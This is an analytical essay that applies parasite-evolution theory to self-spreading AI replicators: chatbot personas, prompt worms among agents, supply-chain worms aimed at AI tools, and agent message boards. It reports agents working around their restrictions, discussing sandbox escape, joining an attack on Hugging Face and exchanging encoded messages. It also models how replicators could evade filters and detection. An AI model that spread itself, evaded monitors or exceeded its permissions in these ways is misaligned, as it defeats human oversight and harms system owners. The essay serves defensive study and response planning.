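In February 2026 Douglas tried to turn the comparison with parasites into something testable. As the first section explained, *Persona Parasitology* treats the underlying pattern as the replicator and the persona as a symptom. Douglas then argues that selection should favor different amounts of harm depending on how the pattern travels:

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Expected harm to the user |
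|---|---|---|
| Long relationship with one user | To keep coming back for weeks or months | Low |
| Posts on forums | To function long enough to post | Higher |
| Text that enters a later model's training data | To upload it once | Highest |
| Messages between models | Nothing | Unclear, since nothing selects against it |

The biological rule behind this table has less support than the essay implies, because biologists still lack good data on whether the route of transmission determines virulence. Douglas also names forums as an exception, where harm might help a pattern spread because a user's public breakdown attracts attention.

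Four predictions follow. Personas should diverge into strains specialized for different routes of spread. They should converge on features that help them survive a move between models, such as a wish for continuity, while arbitrary symbols drift. If AI companies suppress them, subtler versions should appear within months. Finally, harm should tend to be either very mild or very severe.

Douglas set late 2026 as the time to check the first prediction. If the personas still looked uniform by then, that would count against strong selection, though he added that a small affected population might not have had enough generations. Ten months is about 43 one-week generations or 14 three-week generations. A variant with a 10% advantage per generation would become about 60 times as common relative to its rivals over 43 generations, but less than four times as common over 14. A uniform population in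 late 2026 would therefore be strong evidence against strong selection only if the generations were short.

Lopez's collection ends five months before the essay appeared, so it can serve only as a baseline for the test. The baseline is unfavorable on divergence because many of her pairs combined several projects. The same persona might keep up a long relationship, post on forums and write text for future training data, and Douglas says such mixing would count against the parasite view. A second survey could show whether the routes have since separated, as long as it didn't find its cases by looking for spirals.

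The evidence on convergence is ambiguous. The personas shared a wish for continuity and an interest in AI rights, but they also shared symbols such as spirals. Douglas allows that spirals may help the pattern spread. That is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, because symbols that last can be reclassified as useful.

As for evasion, Lopez found personas exchanging encoded messages that their users probably couldn't read. They were doing this before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind most of her cases, on August 7, 2025, so the encoding can't be a response to the withdrawal. The clearest response was a campaign by users, which brought the model back within days. This could have happened without subtler variants outlasting conspicuous ones.

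The effects in Lopez's cases ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. She judged most of the personas harmful because they reinforced false beliefs, but few led to psychosis. Many cases in 2025 were therefore in the middle range of harm, where Douglas expects few cases in the future. He is least sure of this prediction, and public posts are a poor way to test it because people may never post about the mildest personas.

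### Training and demand as a rival explanation

The personas might look alike because the same model kept producing them, even if none descended from another. A commenter on Douglas's essay points out that the training data contain plenty of vaguely spiritual writing, which some users find very engaging. A model trained to please users could learn to produce such writing when a conversation turns spiritual, and then to steer receptive users toward it.

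Lopez's own observations give this explanation considerable support. GPT-4o was almost the only model that started such personas unprompted, although most large models could sustain them. The main themes also seem to have arisen independently in most cases, since users were upset to find that others had "stolen" their insights. When Stenzel and colleagues ran small models on the models' own output, the models also settled into particular phrases without any competition between texts.

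The timing also fits. Lopez found almost nothing before January 2025, although GPT-4o had been available since the previous May. Cases became common at the start of April, just after an update on March 27. People usually blame the overly flattering version released on April 28, but that came too late to explain the rise. From August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, she saw markedly fewer cases, though new ones continued to appear.

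A decline like that doesn't rule out copying. Suppose that 100 personas arise spontaneously in each generation and that each persona leads to 0.5 others on average (an R0 of 0.5). The total settles at 200 new cases per generation, half of them copies. If the spontaneous cases stop, the next three generations bring 100, 50 and 25 cases. Even with copying, the number of cases still depends on the model that produces the spontaneous ones. With an R0 above 1, the personas could have kept spreading without new spontaneous cases.

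The personas were also easiest to sustain on GPT-4o, so withdrawing it would have reduced copying as well as spontaneous cases. The decline shows that the personas depended heavily on one model, but not whether they spread by copying or arose spontaneously. A better test would compare personas grown from different seeds on the same model. If each persona resembled its own seed more than the other seeds, that would show that differences between seeds were inherited. Showing selection would also require counting each seed's descendants, which Lopez did not do.

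Commenters on Lopez's post disagreed about users' role in spreading the texts. One argued that people spread them because they believed a sentient being needed their help, which looks more like misguided altruism than parasitism. Another replied that successful patterns will include such claims whether or not they are true. The first then pointed out that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing which claims move people to act. These views are compatible, because belief can explain why a person copies a text, and selection, if it occurs, explains why some texts become more common than others.

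### Has an LLM agent spread by itself?

As of early December 2026, no LLM agent was publicly known to have spread itself from machine to machine outside a test. In June, *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, a website that follows such incidents, reported no public outbreak and no agent that had persisted for long in the wild. In October, Zhou and Freeman still described small self-replicating models as months away, and Bonifacic also described the threat as a future one.

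Several incidents came close in one respect or another:

| Case | Status | What did the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud and Miasma worms | Confirmed in public software packages | An ordinary program |
| SANDWORM_MODE worm | Secondhand report of spread through AI coding assistants | Reportedly a program that used the assistants |
| Planted instruction file | Blocked attempt on one customer's machine | No reported onward copying |
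| Self-replicating prompts found by OpenAI | Simulation only | Agents |
| Agent message boards | Confirmed spread of a behavior | Agents wrote the posts, but OpenAI launched the agents |

Prompts are much harder to notice than copies of a model's weights, so the absence of a confirmed case is weaker evidence that prompts are not spreading. A prompt could circulate for a long time before anyone thought to look for it.

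*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI system for finding weaknesses discovered prompts that agents copied into their own e-mails and files in simulated environments. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation and plans to train future models against such copying.

An attack on an agent can also succeed without spreading. In October 2026 the company Forever Security found a file on a customer's computer with instructions for a coding agent to install a malicious package. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*, the company blocked the installation before the code ran. In the company's tests, OpenAI's Codex followed the instructions more than 90% of the time. R0 is still zero if the instructions never lead to another copy of themselves, however often agents follow them.

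Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude models entered real systems during an exercise because a misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet. A replicator like the one in the Palisade Research test needs to be able to break into systems, but a break-in alone does not make a copy.

### Supply-chain worms

Self-copying programs called supply-chain worms have spread among developers through the shared packages that developers use to build software. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm typically steals the developer's login keys and uses them to infect packages that the developer publishes.

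On October 8, 2026, a variant of the worm Shai-Hulud appeared in a package from the company Tensorlake on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the worm looked for Claude's settings files and keys to cloud services, and that the infected version has since been removed from the registry. The worm deleted the user's files if defenders canceled the stolen keys, so the usual response of canceling keys before cleaning the machine would destroy data.

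In the trade-off model, harming the host shortens an infection. This worm's deletion of files does not shorten the infection while the worm remains undetected, and could prolong it if defenders hesitate to cancel the keys. As in earlier worms, though, a programmer added the destructive feature.

Miasma, a related worm from mid-2026, used AI tools to launch itself. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* found that it had planted itself in the settings of seven development tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. Opening an infected project folder could be enough to run it. The tools ran the commands in their settings automatically, so even a model that resisted prompt injection perfectly would not have stopped the worm.

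AI assistants may have played a larger part in the spread of SANDWORM_MODE, an npm worm. Antipov (2026), in *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер*, reports that it stole developers' keys and spread through coding assistants using a fake version of an MCP server, which offers tools to an agent. Three days earlier, Antipov (2026), in *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента*, described the security company CrowdStrike's discovery of an npm worm that could destroy files and looked like an AI agent doing normal work. If that resemblance makes worms harder to find, the growing use of agents could help even worms that contain no model.

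All of these are ordinary programs, and their variants appear to come from people who reuse and modify earlier code, as happened with Mirai. These cases show that AI coding tools are now part of the environment where worms spread, but not that prompts, scaffolds or weight copies have begun to evolve there.

### Agents on shared message boards

Agents have also influenced one another on a large scale without copying themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test in which each was supposed to work alone. One set up a message board in a shared software store, and others found it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than a thousand transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports their findings that about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending over 70,000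 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. But if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6% of them ever used the board.

The board had some features of a replicator. Reading its messages led agents to write more, and the messages remained after an agent's run had ended, as some pathogens survive outside a host. Agents also recruited others to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks, and some of those runs crashed. The crashes did little damage to the board because the information stayed on it.

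OpenAI supplied new hosts by continuing to launch agents. Activity around Hugging Face fell on July 12, after many runs had ended and the attack had produced little of use. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they joined because they thought the work would help their peers. Wijk and colleagues' findings are therefore good evidence that a behavior can spread quickly among agents that share a place to write, but the investigation did not test whether selection acted on the messages.

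A separate group of OpenAI agents had used public websites in a similar way in May and June, although their task allowed them only to read the web, not to write to it. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, found about 18,000 posts, mostly on a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, in which agents traded answers and ways around their restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the episode and admitted it had not disclosed it. Outsiders may therefore learn of such spread only months later, if at all.

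Counting the agents is as difficult as counting machines infected by a worm. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks, but an agent can use several names. In September, Fortune (2026) reported traces on 12 more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding more. The list grew because more people were searching. On the German wiki, the agents had almost completely stopped by June 22.

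An observer of the wiki could easily have mistaken planning for selection. An administrator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, and an agent noticed this and saved a backup under a name late in the alphabet. If agents had chosen names at random, the pages left after a few days would also have had names from the end of the alphabet. Von Arx and colleagues could tell the difference because they rebuilt most of the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

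## Which traits detection and shutdown would favor

On the German wiki, deleting pages in alphabetical order favored pages with names late in the alphabet. Such a name would have been useless against almost any other method of deletion. The traits that repeated shutdown favors among AI replicators likewise depend on how defenders choose what to shut down.

*Indiscriminate shutdown*, such as a scheduled restart of every agent, removes all variants at the same rate. *Removal triggered by conspicuous activity* happens when an owner notices a large bill or a ruined task. *Partial detection* catches some variants and misses others, regardless of their effects on their hosts.

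Suppose three variants circulate among agents, and restarts remove infections at a rate of 0.1 per day. The loud variant infects 0.6 new agents a day, but owners notice it and remove it at a further 0.1 per day. The quiet variant infects 0.4 a day, and nobody notices it. The reworded variant is just as quiet but infects only 0.3 a day. Dividing each infection rate by the total removal rate gives R0:

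| Removal | Loud | Quiet | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts only | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| More restarts (a further 0.3 per day for all) | 1.2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Owners notice the loud variant three times as fast | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| A filter removes known wordings (0.3 per day) | 1.2 | 1 | 3 |

The numbers are invented, but each kind of added removal puts a different variant ahead.

A scanner that recognizes every variant equally well has the same effect as extra restarts, because it gives no variant an advantage. *The evolution of parasite virulence under targeted culling and harvesting* (O'Neill, White and Boots, 2023) compares culling strategies in models of wildlife and livestock. For the same total effort, culling only infected animals selected for higher virulence more strongly than culling at random, because all the effort fell on infected hosts. As the pathogen evolved, its R0 also rose, which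 made it harder to eradicate. Removal selects for mildness only when harm itself triggers it. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Wargo and colleagues in which farmers cull once deaths pass a threshold, so mild strains escape.

A company that finds and wipes infected agents regardless of their behavior could favor faster and more damaging replicators, if harm and speed are linked and some copies survive the cleanup. However, biologists have found that culling infected hosts can lower virulence when pathogens often displace one another within a host.

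### Predictions for seven traits

In the last column of the table, "pathogens" and "malware" mark predictions published about those replicators, and applying them to AI agents is an extrapolation. "AI" marks predictions published about patterns that spread among AI systems. "Inference" marks predictions based only on general theory.

| Trait | Predicted direction | Reversed when | Confidence | Origin |
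|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm to the host | Falls | Removal ignores harm, or harm comes after most of the spread | Medium | Pathogens, malware |
| Usefulness to the host | Rises | Owners do not decide which copies survive | Low | AI |
| Speed of spread | Rises | Defenders notice fast spread, or clean hosts run short | Medium | Pathogens |
| Delay before visible activity | More spread before the first sign | Defenders find silent copies too | Medium | Pathogens |
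| Copying fidelity | High in whatever causes further copying | Filters recognize close copies | High | AI |
| Breadth of hosts | Widens | One platform dominates and rarely changes | Low | AI |
| Persistence against movement | Persistence wherever defenders do not clean | Defenders wipe hosts completely while clean ones are plentiful | Medium | Inference |

### Harm and usefulness

Visible harm should fall wherever owners shut down agents that misbehave. Many models also refuse to take on harmful text in laboratory tests, which should reduce harm further. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent an idea to spread, either in a team of six agents writing software together or along a chain of agents that met in pairs. Benign ideas, such as concern for whales, generally spread better than harmful ones, such as the supremacy of AI over people. Harmful ideas spread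 among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody was removing infected agents, so the difference came from the models.

However, a model can refuse only the harm it recognizes. The researchers also developed four texts that made agents do something unwanted, such as deleting a user's files, and all four spread on both models. Similarly, Iliopoulos and colleagues predicted in 2011 that if malware could evolve under detection, selection would favor behavior that looks like an ordinary program's. The prediction in the table is therefore about visible harm. Actual harm will fall with visible harm only if the two are closely linked.

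Messages can also become less harmful without any selection. As agents paraphrased the ideas, the content often drifted toward something other agents accepted more readily. One message about AI supremacy turned into an offer to write monitoring scripts after several hops. Copies that had lost the original idea kept spreading just as well. Someone who sampled only the late copies might attribute the change to defenders when it came from paraphrasing.

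A safeguard that blocks harmful actions but lets the text keep spreading would weaken selection against harm, as a leaky vaccine does. ClawWorm's text kept spreading after researchers blocked its payloads, and any unprotected agent it reached could still have executed them. *Persona Parasitology* notes that competition between replicators inside the same host could also favor harm.

Confidence in this prediction is only medium because the worm record is mixed: quiet Conficker and disruptive Slammer both lasted for years.

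A replicator might do better still by helping its host. Douglas suggests that chatbot personas could eventually settle into mutualism, since personas that are good for their users would last longer and spread more. Users campaigned to bring back GPT-4o because they valued it. Papadopoulos and colleagues provide indirect evidence too. They found that infected agents with coding work to do often kept to that work and didn't pass the idea on. A replicator that helped with the work might avoid this problem, but nobody has tested one.

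Owners also copy agents that work well. If they use an infected agent as the template for new ones, or restore a wiped agent from an infected backup, the replicator gains hosts without infecting them itself. O'Neill and colleagues modeled the equivalent on farms, where replacement animals may arrive already infected. Selection favored lower virulence as more replacements arrived infected, although the effect was weaker when infections were short and left lifelong immunity. This route matters most for scaffolds, because people reuse them whole.

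Confidence that detection and shutdown would favor useful replicators is low because the owner only has to believe that the replicator helps. A replicator can also serve its host at someone else's expense, or leave the host alone while harming others, as Mirai did.

### Speed and delay

Indiscriminate shutdown favors speed because it leaves a slow replicator less time to spread. *AgentWorm* (2026), the revised version of the ClawWorm study, includes two projections in which owners clean either 5% or 50% of infected agents in each round of contacts. A replicator that needs ten rounds before it can infect anyone would still have its host 60% of the time at the lower rate, but only about once in a thousand times at the higher one.

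*Evolutionary Repercussions of Avian Culling on Host Resistance and Influenza Virulence* explains the same pressure in percentages. At the level of virulence that is best for the pathogen, a 1% increase in virulence raises the transmission rate by the same percentage as it shortens the infection. In the earlier example of farm animals, that percentage is 0.67% before the cull. Once the cull begins, 1% more virulence still raises transmission by 0.67% but shortens the infection by only 0.33%, so more virulent strains gain. The paper's model of bird flu predicts this shift even when virulence is far from its best value, as it is likely to be in a newly emerged pathogen.

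How much faster a prompt could come to spread depends on what limits its spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports on simulated workplaces and households in which each person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants never communicated, and an infection could pass between them only through documents their users exchanged. An assistant that read an infected document took on its message 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected.

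With the most susceptible model, no variant could become more infectious per reading, so it could gain an advantage only by getting into more documents or more widely read ones. In populations of 30 assistants, each early infection led to 1.3 to 2.1 others, but the total grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps. Selection for speed would have little effect in a network like this unless variants differed in how often they entered new documents.

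*Emerging pathogen evolution* predicts that selection will favor milder, longer-lasting infections when the pathogen has fewer chances to spread, as when hosts avoid sick individuals or honeybees remove diseased larvae. This seems to conflict with the trade-off model, where fewer chances to spread don't change which strain wins in the long run. They do, however, change which strain grows fastest during an outbreak. With k at 1, cutting b, the highest possible transmission rate, from 9 to 4 lowers the virulence of the fastest-growing strain from 2 to 1. Limits on contact between agents should therefore matter most for selection early in an outbreak.

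The lambda experiment supports this link between growing outbreaks and faster, more harmful strains, but it tested only a bacterial virus. Spreading fast can also attract defenders' attention, as it did with the Slammer worm.

If defenders remove hosts only after something visible happens, the infections that count are those that come before it. *Endogenous viral mutations, evolutionary selection, and containment policy design* gives a formula for COVID-19 when everyone with symptoms isolates:

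R0 = β/μ + β(1 − ν)/γ

Here β is the transmission rate, 1/μ is the average length of the infectious stage before symptoms, ν (nu) is the share of people who develop symptoms, and 1/γ is how long the others remain infectious afterwards. Suppose that β is 1 per day, the early stage lasts one day, 75% develop symptoms, and the rest stay infectious for four more days. R0 is then 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. Doubling the early stage raises R0 to 3, and so does lowering the share with symptoms to 50%. β would have to rise by half to have the same effect.

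*Isolation may select for earlier and higher peak viral load* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that isolation favors viruses that peak early and clear quickly. The conclusions differ because its model fixes when symptoms begin and lets the course of infectiousness evolve. In both models, selection causes more of the spread to happen before symptoms begin. A replicator could likewise spread more before it is noticed, either by becoming noticeable later or by spreading sooner after it arrives, so selection would not necessarily favor long delays. Very early detection would leave little opportunity for either. When symptoms began after one day in the model with fixed symptom onset, even the best-adapted virus generally infected fewer than one other person.

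Dormancy, or waiting without spreading, is a poor strategy in most conditions. If routine shutdowns remove 10% of infections a day, a replicator that waits five days loses about 41% of its hosts before it infects any new ones. Waiting would help only if defenders watched new arrivals closely at first and less closely later. There is therefore medium confidence that more of the spread will come before the first sign of infection, and low confidence that dormancy will become common.

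Prompts have the most room to become less of a burden on their hosts, as ClawWorm's silent carriers showed. A running copy of a model's weights, by contrast, burdens its host almost from the start.

### Copying fidelity

This is the safest of the seven predictions because a lineage dies out if its copies lose whatever causes further copying. It applies only to the part of the replicator that causes copying. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 98% of assistants running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the models tested, ended up with the attacker's message in memory, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to spread it, so more than a quarter of the infected assistants could not pass it on.

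The agent chains in *Mind Viruses* had the opposite problem, because Papadopoulos and colleagues carried forward any agent that still had something to pass on, even if it had lost the original idea. Some texts stayed about as infectious over ten hops but lost their original ideas. When the researchers also scored candidate texts on how well the idea survived, their search found some whose copies stayed close to the original. They conclude that evolutionary pressure pushes such texts toward exact copying. Their results support a narrower claim, that a feature survives repeated copying if something selects for it and often drifts otherwise.

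Partial detection, by contrast, favors copies that differ from the original, because a filter for known wordings is more likely to miss them. Under both pressures, a prompt's wording should vary widely while its core stays stable, provided that enough copies still work to avoid crossing the error threshold.

A filter affects prompts, scaffolds and model weights differently. Prompts change constantly, but many of the variants no longer work, whereas a scaffold can pass on a useful revision exactly. A filter that detects one copy of a model's weights will detect almost all copies, so selection would act mainly on the scaffold and notes that travel with the weights.

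### Breadth and persistence

Douglas borrows the distinction between specialist parasites, which exploit a few kinds of host, and generalists, which exploit many. He suggests that frequent changes of model might favor extreme generalists. Suppose that 60% of agents run the same model. A specialist that infects 80% of those agents on contact, and no others, succeeds in 48% of all contacts. It beats a generalist that infects 45% of agents on contact, whatever model they run. If the main model's share falls to 50%, the specialist's success rate drops to 40% and the generalist does better. If an update instead makes the main model immune to both, the specialist disappears, while the generalist still succeeds in 18% of contacts.

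The experiments suggest that texts can work outside the conditions they were developed in, but not reliably. Texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected them completely. Changing the network could matter as much as changing the model. Texts developed in teams where the first agent could message everyone did badly in teams where the first agent could reach the others only through an intermediary.

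*Share-Borne AI Virus* developed a separate text for each model. The text for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs, and the researchers stopped a search on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. All the assistants in each simulation ran the same model, so a text that worked on several models would have had no advantage. The worm built by Guan and colleagues did spread between Linux, Windows and smart devices, but by reasoning about each machine. Its breadth came from the model's general ability, so it would not require selection for a separate trait.

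Persistence depends on which parts of a host defenders clean. In the agent chains, the conversation was wiped after every session, so the idea could survive only in files. Of the infected agents, 88% had stored it in a file that they loaded at every start, and 55% of these agents' attempts to infect the next agent succeeded. The success rate was lower, at 17%, for agents that had stored the idea elsewhere, mostly because they never brought it up again.

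Copies can also survive outside agents. In one run from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Other lineages stalled for more than 20 steps, then resumed spreading because their documents were still in circulation. Resetting every assistant's memory would not have ended these outbreaks, because the infected documents could have restarted them. Incomplete cleaning would therefore favor copies stored in the places it misses (medium confidence).

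It is harder to predict whether selection would favor staying on a host or moving to the next one. Moving works better while clean hosts are plentiful, especially if owners wipe infected ones completely. Staying becomes more valuable as clean hosts run short. Selection should favor staying for copies of model weights, which are slow to send, and moving for prompts.

### Would selection have time to act?

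Human attackers and reasoning agents may produce these traits long before selection does. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an AI agent revised the texts using a log of what had failed and occasional guidance from people. Lo and Zhao found that directed search could adapt in a few generations when selection alone needed more than a hundred.

Many of the predicted directions could hold despite this objection. A designer who wants a replicator to spread widely faces the same shutdowns and would often arrive at the same traits. The predictions fail when the designer wants something else, as WannaCry's creators did. The objection least affects the prediction about copying fidelity, because a designed text must also survive being rewritten. It more strongly affects the predictions about speed, delay and breadth, since a designer can change those traits in one step.

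A trait can also be common because the model that wrote the texts tends to produce it. The texts in *Mind Viruses* frequently mentioned consciousness, resonance and networks of nodes. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the texts that a model wrote before any selection and in 99% of the most successful ones. Resonance appeared in 29% and 22%. Removing the themes made the texts somewhat less effective on average, but most of the themes' prevalence came from the model that wrote the texts. Lopez saw similar themes in the spiral personas. Since models produce these themes even without selection, their frequency there is weak evidence that they help the personas spread.

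Short outbreaks are a bigger problem for some predictions than for others. In the example at the start of this section, extra restarts give the loud variant an advantage of about 20% per generation over the quiet one, so it needs about 25 generations to grow from 1% of copies to half. The filter gives the reworded variant an R0 2.5 times that of its closest rival, so it would make the same climb in about five generations.

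The longest chains in *Share-Borne AI Virus* reached eight hops, and the Toronto worm's longest lines of descent reached seven generations. To grow from 1% to half of the population in eight generations, a variant needs an advantage of about 78% per generation. Partial detection can easily create an advantage that large. The trade-off between harm and transmission usually can't, so predictions of intermediate virulence would need much longer outbreaks to hold.

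O'Neill and colleagues point out that a fast cull may leave no time for new mutations, but that pathogen populations often already contain different variants. Prompts that agents have been rewording for some time could also have different variants already. Pilgrim and colleagues saw prompts respond within 25 rounds when software copied them. In *Mind Viruses*, most copies did not change, although the paper reports some evidence of adaptation in longer runs.

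Chance also slows selection. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the assistant whose documents others read most in that run. A better variant would probably vanish immediately if it first appeared in an ordinary assistant, and a worse one could become common by landing in a popular document.

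Updates to models and platforms can end a lineage regardless of its traits. The *Share-Borne AI Virus* estimates imply that a chain had a 98% chance of continuing at each hop with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a 71% chance with GPT-5.6 Luna. At those rates, 87% of chains would survive seven further hops with the first model and 9% with the second. Changing the standing instructions can have a larger effect. In *Mind Viruses*, a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, and a search found no texts that could overcome it.

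Douglas acknowledges that such changes might drive lineages extinct instead of producing generalists. If that happens every few months, the replicators in circulation will mostly be recent, and their traits will reflect how they began more than what defenders have removed. This would weaken the predictions for prompts and for scaffolds that rely on a company's model, although infected documents could outlast an update and reach the new model. The developer's updates don't reach a copy of the weights running on someone else's hardware. Lineages of such copies could last long enough for slow selection to matter, but they also vary the least.

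## What follows for monitoring and response

If replicators can change, one variant can spread while the others die out, so a company may find fewer infected agents every week without having contained the outbreak. Defenders would need to estimate R0 and the generation time, find out how many infected agents show no symptoms, and trace which variants descend from which.

### Growth and generation time

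Defenders can't observe R0 directly, but they can estimate it from how fast an outbreak grows. If the number of infected agents doubles every d days and the generation time is T days, then early in the outbreak

R0 ≈ 2^(T/d)

An outbreak that doubles every two days has an R0 of about 1.4 if the generation time is one day, and an R0 of about 4 if it is four days. Misjudging the generation time can therefore matter as much as miscounting infections. These values are approximate because the calculation assumes that every infection takes equally long to cause the next ones.

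Laboratory success rates cannot replace this estimate. *AgentWorm* assumes five contacts per round when projecting spread. At the average success rate of 63%, five contacts give 3.15 new infections per round, but two would give only 1.26.

Generation time also determines how long defenders have to respond. At an R0 of 2.5, an outbreak that starts with one agent needs at least 11 generations to reach 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. That takes at least 11 hours if each generation lasts an hour, or 11 days if each lasts a day. Zha and Wang expect that a prompt could reach every connected agent within minutes if the agents reread their stored tasks often enough. A weekly report would come too late to help against such a prompt, but it might be adequate for the small weight-based replicators that Zhou and Freeman expect to double in days.

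### Why random samples help

Most reports of infection will come from owners who noticed something wrong. If a fixed share of infections is noticeable, these reports understate the size of the outbreak but show its growth correctly. A changing share distorts the apparent growth too. For example, if infections double in each generation while the noticeable share halves, the number of reports stays the same, and R0 appears to be 1 when it is 2.

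Defenders could avoid this problem by inspecting the stored files and memories of randomly chosen agents, whether or not anyone had complained. If they find 20 infected agents among 1,000, and 50 among another 1,000 one generation later, the estimated growth factor is 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 4.2. Two surveys of this size would show that the outbreak was growing, but would leave R0 quite uncertain.

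The same surveys would show how many infected agents had no symptoms. Under a rule Fraser and colleagues derived for human diseases, isolating hosts when symptoms appear can stop an outbreak with an R0 of 2.5 only if less than 40% of transmission comes from hosts without symptoms.

Sampling is a poor way to catch an outbreak early. If defenders inspect 1,000 agents and find no infections, up to about 0.3% of the population could still be infected, or 120 agents in a population of 40,000. Owners' reports are better for early warning, though they are worse for estimating how many agents are infected.

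Nobody has a list of all agents from which to draw a fair sample. *AgentWorm* relied on OpenClaw users who publish their settings, and who may be unusual. None of the 36 backup files in its sample had tool isolation, but even if the sample had been truly random, that result would be compatible with up to 9.7% of users having it. Companies that host agents could sample much better, but they would have to inspect their customers' private files.

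To tell whether selection is making a variant more common, defenders also need to know which copy came from which. Agents reword prompts, so a log of what each agent read before it became infected would be better evidence of descent than similar wording. Suppose a variant's share of a random sample rises from 10% to 30% over five generations. If selection caused the whole rise, the variant has an advantage of about 31% per generation. But the share could also have risen because someone released new copies, or because a popular model reworded other variants into this one. Selection is the more likely explanation if the new copies descend from older copies of the same variant and the variant gains share in several separate groups of agents.

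### How many agents need protection

Some defenses make an agent immune to a replicator. If a share c of agents is immune and any agent is equally likely to meet any other, each infection causes R0 × (1 − c) new ones. The outbreak shrinks once this number is below 1, so the share of immune agents must satisfy

c > 1 − 1/R0

With an illustrative R0 of 2.5, more than 60% of agents must be immune (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). If R0 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.2, as in the example of the two surveys, the required share could be from 33% to 76%.

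If a perfect defense would have to reach 60% of agents to stop an outbreak, a defense that prevents 80% of the infections that would otherwise occur has to reach 75% (0.6 ÷ 0.8). A defense that prevents less than 60% won't stop the outbreak even if every agent has it.

The rule also misleads defenders who calculate R0 from the average number of contacts when a few agents have far more than the rest. Suppose that half of all contacts with a clean agent lead to infection, and that an infected agent makes five contacts on average before its owner cleans it. Multiplying the two gives 2.5. But if 90% of agents make two contacts and 10% make 32, defenders must instead multiply by the average squared number of contacts divided by the average number, as in the earlier formula for uneven networks:

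R0 = 0.5 × ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = 0.5 × 106/5 = 10.6

Defenders who protected agents at random would now have to reach 91% of them. If they protected only the busiest 10%, R0 would fall to 0.36.

Immunity also protects less when the agents without it are clustered. If 60% of agents are immune but the other 40% belong to a few companies and mostly contact one another, R0 within those companies stays close to 2.5.

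### Tests of proposed defenses

The cheapest defense is to tell agents to be careful. The *AgentWorm* researchers took safety instructions that OpenClaw users had published and tested three levels of them on four models. The table shows how often the worm succeeded:

| Added instructions | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
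| Also: treat outside text as data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Also: never change your own settings at a stranger's request | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

The second level did little better than the first. Its worse result for skills could be chance, since each route had only 60 trials per level. The third level cut the overall success rate by 43%, less than the 60% needed to stop an outbreak with an R0 of 2.5. In the paper's projection, with five contacts per round, owners would have to clean about 65% of infected agents each round to end the outbreak, compared with 76% without the instructions.

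These instructions often failed because they were in the same file as the worm's text. The models gave both equal authority and tended to follow whichever was more specific. Defenses outside the model don't depend on which text it follows. In the earlier tests, isolating an agent's tools stopped the worm completely, but blocking only the commands its payload needed still let some agents spread it.

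Of the 36 backup files, 29 required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't protect against a text that arrives in a conversation the agent has already accepted. The researchers recommend that isolation be on by default, but an isolated agent also loses legitimate changes to its instruction files when the session ends.

Users may abandon a defense if it is inconvenient. One OpenClaw user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, and went back to an older version. OpenAI's new monitoring also adds computing overhead, which Constantin (2026) puts at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

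*AgentWorm* also proposes two defenses but doesn't test either. One would keep the developer's instructions in a protected part of the model's input and screen outside messages before the model reads them. The other would secure the skill marketplace with compulsory checks, publishers' digital signatures and limited permissions for each skill. Scanners have trouble recognizing harmful instructions written in ordinary language, and the redesigned worm had already passed the scanner on Hermes Agent.

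Zha and Wang's defense targets a sequence of three events: untrusted text enters storage, the agent rereads it, and the agent then does something that could spread it. Software outside the model tracks where each piece of stored text came from and interrupts the sequence at different points:

- The agent cannot change the files that define its identity and basic rules. Only an administrator can.
- The agent cannot reread stored text from an untrusted source while it is able to take risky actions.
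- New memories go into a separate store. They become trusted only if they fit a fixed format that has no room for instructions about future behavior.
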